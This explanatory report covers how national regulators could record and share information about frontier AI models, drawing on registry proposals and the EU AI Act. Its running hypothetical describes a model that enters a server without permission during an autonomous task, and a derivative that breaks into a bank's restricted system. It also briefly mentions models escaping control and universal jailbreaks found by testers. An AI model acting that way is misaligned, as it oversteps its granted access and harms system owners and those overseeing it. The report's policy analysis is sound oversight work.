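# Sharing information about frontier AI models between national regulators

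## What regulators would share, and why one country's records are not enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a handful of companies can build one, but its users may live anywhere, so the regulator that can question the developer is often in a different country from the regulators whose citizens rely on the model. Sharing information about frontier models means lawfully getting what one of these regulators knows to the others in time to be useful.

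*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) observed that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess at what their rivals were building. It proposed a national registry, an official collection of records that developers must supply and update. Each model's entry, called its model record, covers the model's identity, developer, training, tests, deployment and incidents. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a fuller design, also at the national level, but wanted countries to be able to recognise each other's entries.

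### One model in forty-one countries

Suppose a company trains a model in its home country over four months. This takes an enormous amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and several laws use it to determine which models they cover. The trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Deployment comes later, when somebody puts the model to use.

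For the next seven months only the company's own staff use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as the use of a system to perform tasks and generate value only inside the organisation that made it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work in the laboratory, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. The narrower definition fits the seven months. Such a period is plausible, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) opens by predicting that the most advanced systems will first go to work inside the companies that develop them. Staff may also run these systems with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and give them access to the company's own code.

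During those months, while carrying out a long task by itself, the model enters a server it has no permission to use. The company reports this to the authority in its home country and carries on. It then sells a smaller, cheaper version in forty other countries. This version is a derivative model, which a developer makes by further training, compressing or copying the behaviour of an earlier model. Three weeks after the launch, the derivative model gets into a restricted system at a bank in one of those countries.

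The terms "home authority" and "host authority" come from bank supervision. The home authority supervises a company where it is based, and a host authority supervises its activity in another country. An AI institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, may also have relevant information, but it usually can't compel or punish companies. The table assumes that the home country has a reporting law and that the institute belongs to neither the home country nor the bank's country.

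| Stage | Home authority | Host authority | AI institute elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's name and perhaps the compute, if the law requires a report | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |
| Internal use | Summaries and the report of the first incident, with little means of checking them | Nothing | Its own test results, if the developer grants access |
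| Sale abroad | Documents on the version sold, but little about its use in other countries | Public documents, filings under its own law, complaints and press reports | Results for the version it tested, which may not be the version on sale |
| Incident at the bank | The earlier, similar incident | The facts of the new one | Possibly a test result that pointed to the behaviour |

Between them the three bodies hold enough to see a pattern. None of them can see it alone.

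The home authority's column is optimistic. Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors reveal information about a model on the market, whether its developer likes it or not. They can't do this for a model in internal use, so even the home authority depends on what the company chooses or has to report.

Each of the forty countries could demand the whole file as a condition of sale. A country with a large market can probably enforce this, but the company may prefer to stay out of a small one. Even the country with the large market would receive the file only at launch, many months after the company's staff began using the model. Forty separate demands would also produce forty copies of the same secrets and, quite possibly, forty slightly different names for the same model. Model names are already ambiguous. According to McKernon and colleagues, GPT-3 was a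 family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty.

Something close to the hypothetical happened in 2026 with Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic developed and considered too good at finding security holes for general release. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the preview version and published an assessment (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it could not test the model. In June, a US export order shut down other versions, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access while some early corporate testers kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).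 By September, ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*).

The British position was fragile as well. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Washington had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure, and allowed the British institute access only in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was confident about the new arrangement but added that one has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when the technology is someone else's. These cases concerned access to a model for testing, which is much more to ask for than a copy of a record. Still, what an authority knew about Mythos depended heavily on the company and its home government, and very little on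 how many people in the authority's own country the model might affect.

### Four kinds of information

Basic identifying information is probably the most useful part of a model record, because without it two authorities cannot tell whether they are discussing the same model. The developer supplies this information, which in McKernon and colleagues' list includes the company's legal name and emergency contacts, the name of the model family, a unique name for each version, the date of deployment and whether the version is still on the market. They consider most of it low-risk, since much of it is already public. But if a model has not been announced, competitors could learn from the existence of a record that a training run has taken place. Charnock and colleagues include early knowledge of a new run among the business secrets that a disclosure could reveal.

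Technical documentation describes how the company built the model: its size and architecture, the compute, the amount and sources of the training data, the hardware, and the security around the weights. The developer writes this too, and an outsider would struggle to reconstruct it. A leak would mostly do commercial harm, but it would also do some harm to the public. McKernon and colleagues warn that training techniques could help a less careful group build a similar model. A description of the security measures would also help someone trying to steal the weights. Even a single number can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that rivals who saw a company move a large share of its computing to internal models might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. Hadfield and colleagues would keep the weights and the training data out of the registry.

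Developers test their own models, and AI institutes and independent evaluators test some of them too. One such evaluator is METR, a research organisation that has examined internal models at several companies. A test score alone usually reveals little that could be misused, but the method behind it may show someone how to do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI once gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. Government testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, and the companies used the findings to make repairs. Anyone who had obtained the findings before the repairs would have had a working attack. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) sensibly proposes that in such cases the institute receive the full methods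 and results in confidence, then write a summary for the public.

The developer will often write the first report of an incident too, though victims and employees may know facts that the developer doesn't know or would rather leave out. A report can describe a flaw that has not been fixed, damage the company's reputation and invite enforcement. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage a company from looking hard at its own practices. This matters most for near misses, which outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about. The Independent Singapore reported in *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* that Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, wants countries to share near misses as well, following the model of aviation. Incident reports cover failures but not the ordinary operation before them, and no sharing arrangement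 can change that. An authority that receives only incident reports has no baseline against which to judge them.

Developers already sort their information in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to give governments "model information", "evaluation results" and "mitigation plans" if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and the company has not dealt with the risk. The assessors gave the plan half marks on this point because its promises are hedged with words such as "may" and "aim to".

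### Four ways to pass it on

Publication is the simplest way to share information because it reaches all forty host authorities at once and needs no agreement with any of them. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, full text on Government.nl). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test protocols and benchmarking tools. Because the commitment covers only non-sensitive findings, the report of the server incident in the hypothetical would almost certainly stay out of the repository, at least until the company had fixed the fault.

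An authority can instead share information when another authority requests it. It keeps control, since it sees who is asking and why, and it can send one document instead of the whole file. But the requesting authority has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe this problem in a domestic setting, where a regulator with the power to demand code and weights cannot use it against a company or system it has never heard of. The problem is worse across a border, because a host authority will not ask about a model during the seven months in which it does not know the model exists.

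An unprompted warning avoids that problem, but the sender must recognise that somebody abroad needs the information. The home authority in the example received a report about one server at one company and may have seen no reason to alert forty countries that did not yet have the model. Several governments now want this kind of exchange. The signatories in Paris called rapid alert systems essential. The 22 leaders who first endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 urged governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, goes a step further by naming the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a channel for sensitive reporting. Using that alliance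 probably makes reporting faster and more secret, but it leaves out most of the countries where people use the models.

With a pooled database, many authorities put records into one store and search it themselves. No authority has to guess which records others need, and the bank's supervisor could find the earlier incident within minutes, provided that both authorities had entered the model under the same name. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes a similar proposal, made by about 400 scientists in October 2026, for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Authorities would have to agree on common definitions before building a pool's software. A pool is also an attractive target because a single break-in could expose every contributor's secrets, and a country that distrusts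 one member may withhold records from all of them. Pooling suits basic information identifying models far better than details of unrepaired weaknesses.

### What an arrangement has to settle

Secrecy law restricts each of these exchanges except publication. An official who sends a company's confidential file abroad may commit an offence at home unless there is a legal gateway, a provision of law that lets one authority pass confidential information to another. Authorities often add a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written arrangement, usually not legally binding, on how they will cooperate. An MoU can name contacts and set formats and deadlines, but it cannot normally lift a statutory duty of secrecy.

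Signing an agreement is also weak evidence that a country shares any information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, has one indicator for having signed a cooperation arrangement, memorandum or joint statement on AI with another country, and a separate one for joint investigations, enforcement assistance or information cooperation that has taken place since 2024.

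Five questions help to tell a working arrangement from a promise, and they apply to bank supervisors and aviation regulators as much as to AI authorities:

1. What does the authority record, and about which models, products or firms?
2. Who checks that the record is true?
3. What law permits the authority to share it?
4. What limits the recipient's use of it? The usual limits are use limitation, a rule that shared information may serve only the purposes agreed when it was given, and originator consent, a rule that the recipient may not pass it on without the permission of the authority that supplied it.
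5. What happens when someone breaks the rules, whether a company that files a false record or an authority that leaks a true one?

The Paris Declaration does poorly on this test. Its signatories see value in sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, but they have yet to align their definitions of such incidents. They rely on national oversight and independent evaluators for checking. The text contains no legal gateway, no rule on what a recipient may do with another government's information, and no penalty. It goes no further on sharing between governments than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Neither the United States nor China signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content but said that without enforcement, and without people to follow up, "it will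 never work", as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. That may be too dismissive, because most MoUs are not binding either, and regulators can still share confidential files under an MoU if national laws supply the gateway and the penalties.

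## The proposed national registry of models

Regulators need records of frontier models before they can share them. In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that countries start by finding out who was training the largest generative models. Developers would have to register any model above a threshold, proposed as near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would confidentially tell the government the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, and existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might be enough to begin.

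The proposal was light in most respects, since developers would not have to pass a test or obtain a licence. But nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration, and a developer that filed a deceptive description could lose its registration and therefore its customers. Hadfield had been a policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, so the proposal came from someone with ties to the industry. She and her co-authors expected that most of those who complied would mean no harm, and that evasion would identify the others for closer attention. However, the government would need some other way to detect evasion, because a registry does not provide one.

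### The 2024 design

Hadfield was also one of the four authors of the much longer proposal of 2024, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. McKernon and colleagues kept the confidentiality and the ban on using unregistered models. They again left out licensing, because they thought safety standards for AI were still too immature to enforce. Ideally they would have selected models by testing for dangerous capabilities, but they judged the available tests inadequate and fell back on quantities that roughly track capability. In their example, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

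- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one)
- at least 10¹² active parameters (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and some models use only a fraction of them at a time)
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or if it has made dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyber-attacks, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself.

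They chose numbers that would exclude every model released before January 2024 and catch the next generation. For each model that qualifies, the developer would file the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Company and version | Legal identity and contacts; names of the model family and version; release date and market status |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
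| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
| Compute | FLOP for the original training and all later training, to within 10% of an independent assessment |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a list, but not their sources or copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, any external memory, and the kinds of input and output, but not enough detail to copy the model |
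| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters in FLOP per second, and the name of any cloud provider, but not the location |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, code, training data and personal information |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests the developer has already run, including successful attacks on the safeguards |
| Function | Main purpose in plain language, major alternative uses, and links to public documentation |
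| Monitoring | Which safety indicators the developer watches after release, what triggers a response, and when it will alert the government |

The list does not include incidents, which McKernon and colleagues would leave to a separate database that could link to the registry. They don't say who would make the "independent assessment" of compute. Their design includes penalties for failing to register properly, but no regular inspections that would discover a wrong number.

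Under the proposal, a developer would register a model before releasing it to the public. The proposal discusses an earlier deadline and lists industries that have one: American companies register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacture, and a nuclear plant faces review from the design phase. It also acknowledges that an AI model could do harm before release, for instance by escaping control during a test. It sets the later deadline because early filings would contain guesses and cover many models that never reach the market, and because governments lacked the staff to process them. This is a reasonable place to start, but it gives AI a later deadline than all three of those industries. In the example of the model sold in forty-one countries, the registry would have no record of the model during the seven months in which only the company's staff used it.

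After the first filing, the developer would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues rejected the quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department was then proposing, because they would mean constant work for little extra information. To avoid a full filing for every small revision, they would let developers group versions of a model into a family. They borrowed this idea from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register several strengths of a drug together if the active ingredient is the same. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. For any other version, the developer would only have to submit its name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would have to start a new family.

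To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the security and safety requirements of the most capable one. The 20% rule has another gap if each new version counts as the baseline for the next, because four successive increases of 19% would double the compute (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without triggering a full filing. Measuring each increase from the last complete submission would close this gap.

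The main penalty for not registering a model would be lost sales, because businesses would have to check that the models they use are registered, much as banks have to verify their customers' identities. Developers that failed to comply would also face fines set as a percentage of turnover. The government would run the registry itself, partly to build up expertise. The proposal cites Boeing as a warning about outsourcing, since investigators traced some of the company's failures to the system under which it certified parts of its own work.

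Only approved officials within the government could read the entries. The public could use a search portal only to check whether a model was registered. Taken literally, this rule would give a foreign regulator no more access than a member of the public. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal's aims of international cooperation and rapid information exchange between governments in an emergency.

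### Reporting before and during training

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would send the British government a "training run report". They would send a first version before training and fuller ones during training, before release and after release. Ideally, the versions due before training and before release would arrive at least a month ahead. The report would cover tests of the model's capabilities and the computing used to train it, including the number, type and location of the chips. A policy manager and two technical experts could handle the work.

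In the same hypothetical, this schedule gives the home authority a year's notice before the sales begin: one month before training, four months of training and seven months of internal use. Under the McKernon design, a registry filing might arrive only as the sales began.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, started from a promise that companies had already made. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them committed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield listed what they could disclose before a run:

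- the expected start and end dates, compute, training data and capability level
- how they will watch for dangerous surprises during training
- the location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster
- its security
- who will test the model, and how much time and support the testers will get

So much detail lets an official check the figures against one another. Compute, the length of the run, the amount of data and the predicted capability should be roughly in proportion, and a mismatch would justify questions. Suppose a company reports using 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds. Its cluster must have averaged nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the company also reports a total capacity of 2 × 10¹⁸, at least one of its figures is wrong. McKernon and colleagues would collect the capacity but not the training dates, so an official could not make this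 check from their record alone. The check would also fail to catch a company that falsified all its figures consistently.

Some proposals would eventually require companies to get approval for training runs as well as report them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a process in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a case that it is acceptably safe, and might eventually need approval before they begin.

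Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues paid more attention to who would receive the information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that governments receive everything, including plans for upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses, but not on how the company built the model. A developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own. Government agencies could also divide the information, with a cybersecurity agency receiving the cyber findings and a biosecurity agency the biological ones. Kolt and colleagues left open whether a date or a level of capability should trigger reporting, and whether governments should receive reports before everyone else.

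Hadfield's and McKernon's proposed registries would keep the record within one government, while Kolt and colleagues would share some information with competitors and outside experts. Belfield would publish some information and give the rest to trusted actors, with home governments as the main example. None of these proposals clearly entitles a host authority to the confidential information, although Mulani and Whittlestone hoped their pilot would later coordinate with foreign governments.

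Much of the debate in 2026 was about access to finished models. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies voluntarily give a standards body their models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) explained that an American executive order of June 2026 also called for a framework for access up to 30 days before release. Mulani and Whittlestone had already argued that access cannot replace a report. A report can include tests the government cannot run and facts nobody can learn by using the model, and it can arrive before training ends.

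### How a record becomes inaccurate

A registry entry that was accurate when filed can be wrong a month later. The simplest cause is that the developer changes the model, for example by improving it or removing a safeguard, but keeps the same name. The entry then stays as it was until the next half-yearly review, and a foreign authority that looks up the name in the meantime will read about a version that is no longer running.

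A product may also contain several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that powerful systems now combine models with one another and with other software, and that their abilities also depend on the computing power used to run them. A bank that reports an incident will probably know the product's name but may not know which model handled the request. Separate registry entries for each model would also not describe what the models can do together.

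Derivative models cause a different problem. A company can train a small model on a large one's answers and pass on much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. A model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data needs only about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below McKernon's general threshold, so the developer might not have to register even the model's name. If the cheaper version that got into the bank was of this kind, the supervisor might find a record of the large model but nothing connecting the two.

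Registration at release can miss internal models entirely. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers explain how their internal models relate to the public ones, for example whether one is a derivative of the other. Regulators would get this information shortly before the public. Developers would also report what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones, and publish new test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. These disclosures would fill much of the gap, but they would still depend on developers' own accounts.

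Compute figures can go out of date as well. Take a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens of training data. For every token, training needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
= 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³)
= 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

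Suppose a developer trains a model using 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU law's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in several American rules, so the developer files only in Europe. Some months later it trains the same model further, using another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is now 1.08 × 10²⁶, so the developer must also file in the United States, possibly under the same model name. If it doesn't update the European record, that record shows less than half of the true compute. The American authority receives a filing for what looks like a new model.

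McKernon and colleagues do count later training towards the total, but they also allow a margin of error. An error of 10% would let the developer report 1.08 × 10²⁶ as 9.8 × 10²⁵ and stay off the registry. An authority could prevent this by requiring a filing from 9 × 10²⁵ upwards. It would also need a rule for reinforcement learning, a kind of later training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, so a company that counts only the learning steps will get a lower total.

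### Identifying a model without relying on its name

The most exact identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file of weights. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single number gives a completely different one. If the developer registers the hash, an inspector who later gets access to the weights can confirm that they are the ones on record. An inspector can't tell from a mismatch how much the model has changed, because rounding the weights, which companies often do to save memory, changes the hash as completely as months of retraining would.

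Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was derived from the other. After brief further training, a model's weights usually remain numerically close to those of the original, while the weights of models trained separately from scratch do not show this similarity. The method fails where one model was trained on another's answers, because the two sets of weights may have no common origin. It also requires access to both sets, which the registry would not hold, so an inspector would have to make the comparison at the company's premises.

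A host authority normally has access only to a model's outputs. It can put the same questions to a product many times, record how often each answer appears, and repeat the exercise later. A marked change in the answers is good evidence that something in the service has changed, which might be the model, a filter or the model's standing instructions. Similar answers do not prove that the model is the same, since a developer may have trained a derivative model to imitate its parent. Output tests are also useless for undisclosed internal use, because the authority cannot query the model. These tests can support a developer's declaration or cast doubt on it, but they cannot replace it.

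### Objections to a registry

Companies may complain that registration is a burden. Belfield answers that a training run is long, expensive and carefully planned, so the company already has the information, and writing it down costs a small fraction of what the run does. McKernon and colleagues argue similarly, and their proposal limits the number of full filings by grouping models into families and setting thresholds. The argument is persuasive for a single registry, but less so if there are forty registries that do not recognise one another's entries.

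Cuéllar also co-wrote a more sceptical article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which examined registration alongside disclosure, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of it, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing could take months or years to set up and could favour rich companies over small ones, and adds that many such concerns also apply to registration. The registry's high thresholds protect small companies for now, but governments would still need staff able to read the filings.

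Leaks are a more serious worry. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less information and, above all, leaving out the location of hardware. Belfield is less concerned about location, because a cluster that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide from satellites, but would share it only with trusted governments if publication increased the risk. Neither proposal covers test results that describe a working attack.

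A duty to disclose test results, like pressure to publish them, may deter some companies from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues raise this problem and suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The McKernon design is vulnerable to it because developers must report the results of any tests they have run but are not required to run particular tests. A company that tested very little would have a short record and could look safer than a careful competitor.

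The compute threshold is probably the weakest part of the proposal. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without having to register under this threshold. Charnock and colleagues point out that compute spent on running a model can also raise its performance well beyond what its training compute would suggest. McKernon and colleagues reply that compute is only one of several triggers, that governments should revise the numbers continually, and that capability tests should supplement or replace them as soon as the tests are good enough.

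Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could keep revising the criteria successfully, and would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed one possible threshold. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, it would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company threshold is a better way to decide who must report, because a company can't avoid reporting by training its next model more efficiently. Regulators would still need records of individual models, because a bank's supervisor can't tell from a company's accounts which of its models got into the bank's systems.

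## Model records in the European Union and the rule for sharing them abroad

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires companies to document their models, report certain events and answer questions. Some of the resulting records go to Brussels, and the rest stay in the companies' own files until an authority asks for them. The EU has no registry of frontier models like the ones Hadfield and McKernon proposed. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products built on them.

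The duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties began to apply in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

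### From the training run to the first incident

Suppose an American company plans to train the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the registry example and sell it in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, 2025). The presumption would cover this model, whose compute is nearly five times that threshold. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) offers two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. An official who obtained both estimates could check one against the other.

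The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page in its online edition of the Act, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. A company reserves its chips long before a run of this size, so it should know early, and the AI Office could hear of the model before training has finished. The Office may learn little, because the provider only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and a compute figure may be enough for that. The provider can add arguments that its model is exceptionally harmless, which the Commission can reject. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

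The technical documentation is much more detailed. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to write it and keep it up to date, covering at least the items listed in Annex XI of the Act, which include the architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the annex adds test methods and results. This covers most of what McKernon and colleagues wanted in a registry entry. But the provider keeps the documentation and hands it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks.

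A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The code includes a standard documentation form, with fields for a unique model name, evidence of authenticity (such as a hash, if the company distributes the weights) and any earlier model on the market that the provider used to make this one. A shared record would need nearly the same identifiers, but the form also stays with the company until an authority requests it.

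The AI Office receives the code's Model Report without having to ask for it. A signatory sends one for each model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on the EU market, or shortly afterwards if it has a good reason for the delay. The report describes the model and its expected uses, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators. The company must update it when the risks change materially. The Act does not require a company that did not sign the code to send a Model Report, but the company must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (the Act, as reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

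Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) notes. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that enters a server without permission and damages nothing would probably fall outside this definition. Signatories to the code must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report within five days. Neither text covers near misses in general.

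| Event | What the AI Office receives unasked | What it has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns that training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | A notification, within two weeks | Almost everything else about the model |
| Release in the EU | A Model Report, if the company signed the code | The technical documentation |
| Serious incident | The provider's report | Logs, further evidence and access to the model |
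| Ordinary operation | Updates to the Model Report, complaints and tips from whistleblowers | Data on use, and access for testing |

### Checking what a company has filed

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model's provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of the member states.

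In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how these evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the same level of access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Outside experts who evaluate for the Commission must disclose their interests, and the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months.

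This is far stronger on paper than anything in the registry proposals, which hardly explained how a government would discover a false entry. To make it work in practice, the Commission needs staff and cooperative companies. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff and that the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the American export orders. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

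Companies that build their own AI system on somebody else's model can also bring problems to the AI Office, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A bank would not qualify just because a model had broken into its systems, though it could still approach its national authorities.

### Internal use and testing

The Act is hardest to apply to the seven months of internal use in the example, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model normally counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they are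 not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and do not involve a model with systemic risk.

The exception does not cover a model of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That may not matter, because the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the Union, and this company's staff work in America. If the company also intends to sell only a smaller version of the model in Europe, it can argue that it is not yet a provider and does not have to notify the AI Office. If it plans to sell the large model there, the two-week rule suggests that it should notify the office early, although that rule is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for development. Either way, the Commission would have a weak basis for demanding a full account of the internal use.

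The incidents of 2026 made this a public dispute because the models involved were still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, complained that its rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce them from testing onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official said more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

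Under either version, the AI Office gets its powers when the harm reaches Europe, which is too late to start keeping a record of the model. Before then, it would have no clear right to ask about the model. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading of the law could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The companies would have a reasonable argument in such a clash.

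### When a modified model counts as new

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its own provider trains further is still the same model. If the company in the registry example adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, it therefore updates its European documentation.

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider in their own right if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields'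 *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A small company that cannot find out how much compute its supplier used may therefore face a threshold several times lower than a company that can.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own purposes from providers' obligations. But removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a dangerous modification may not create a new provider or a new record. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the change.

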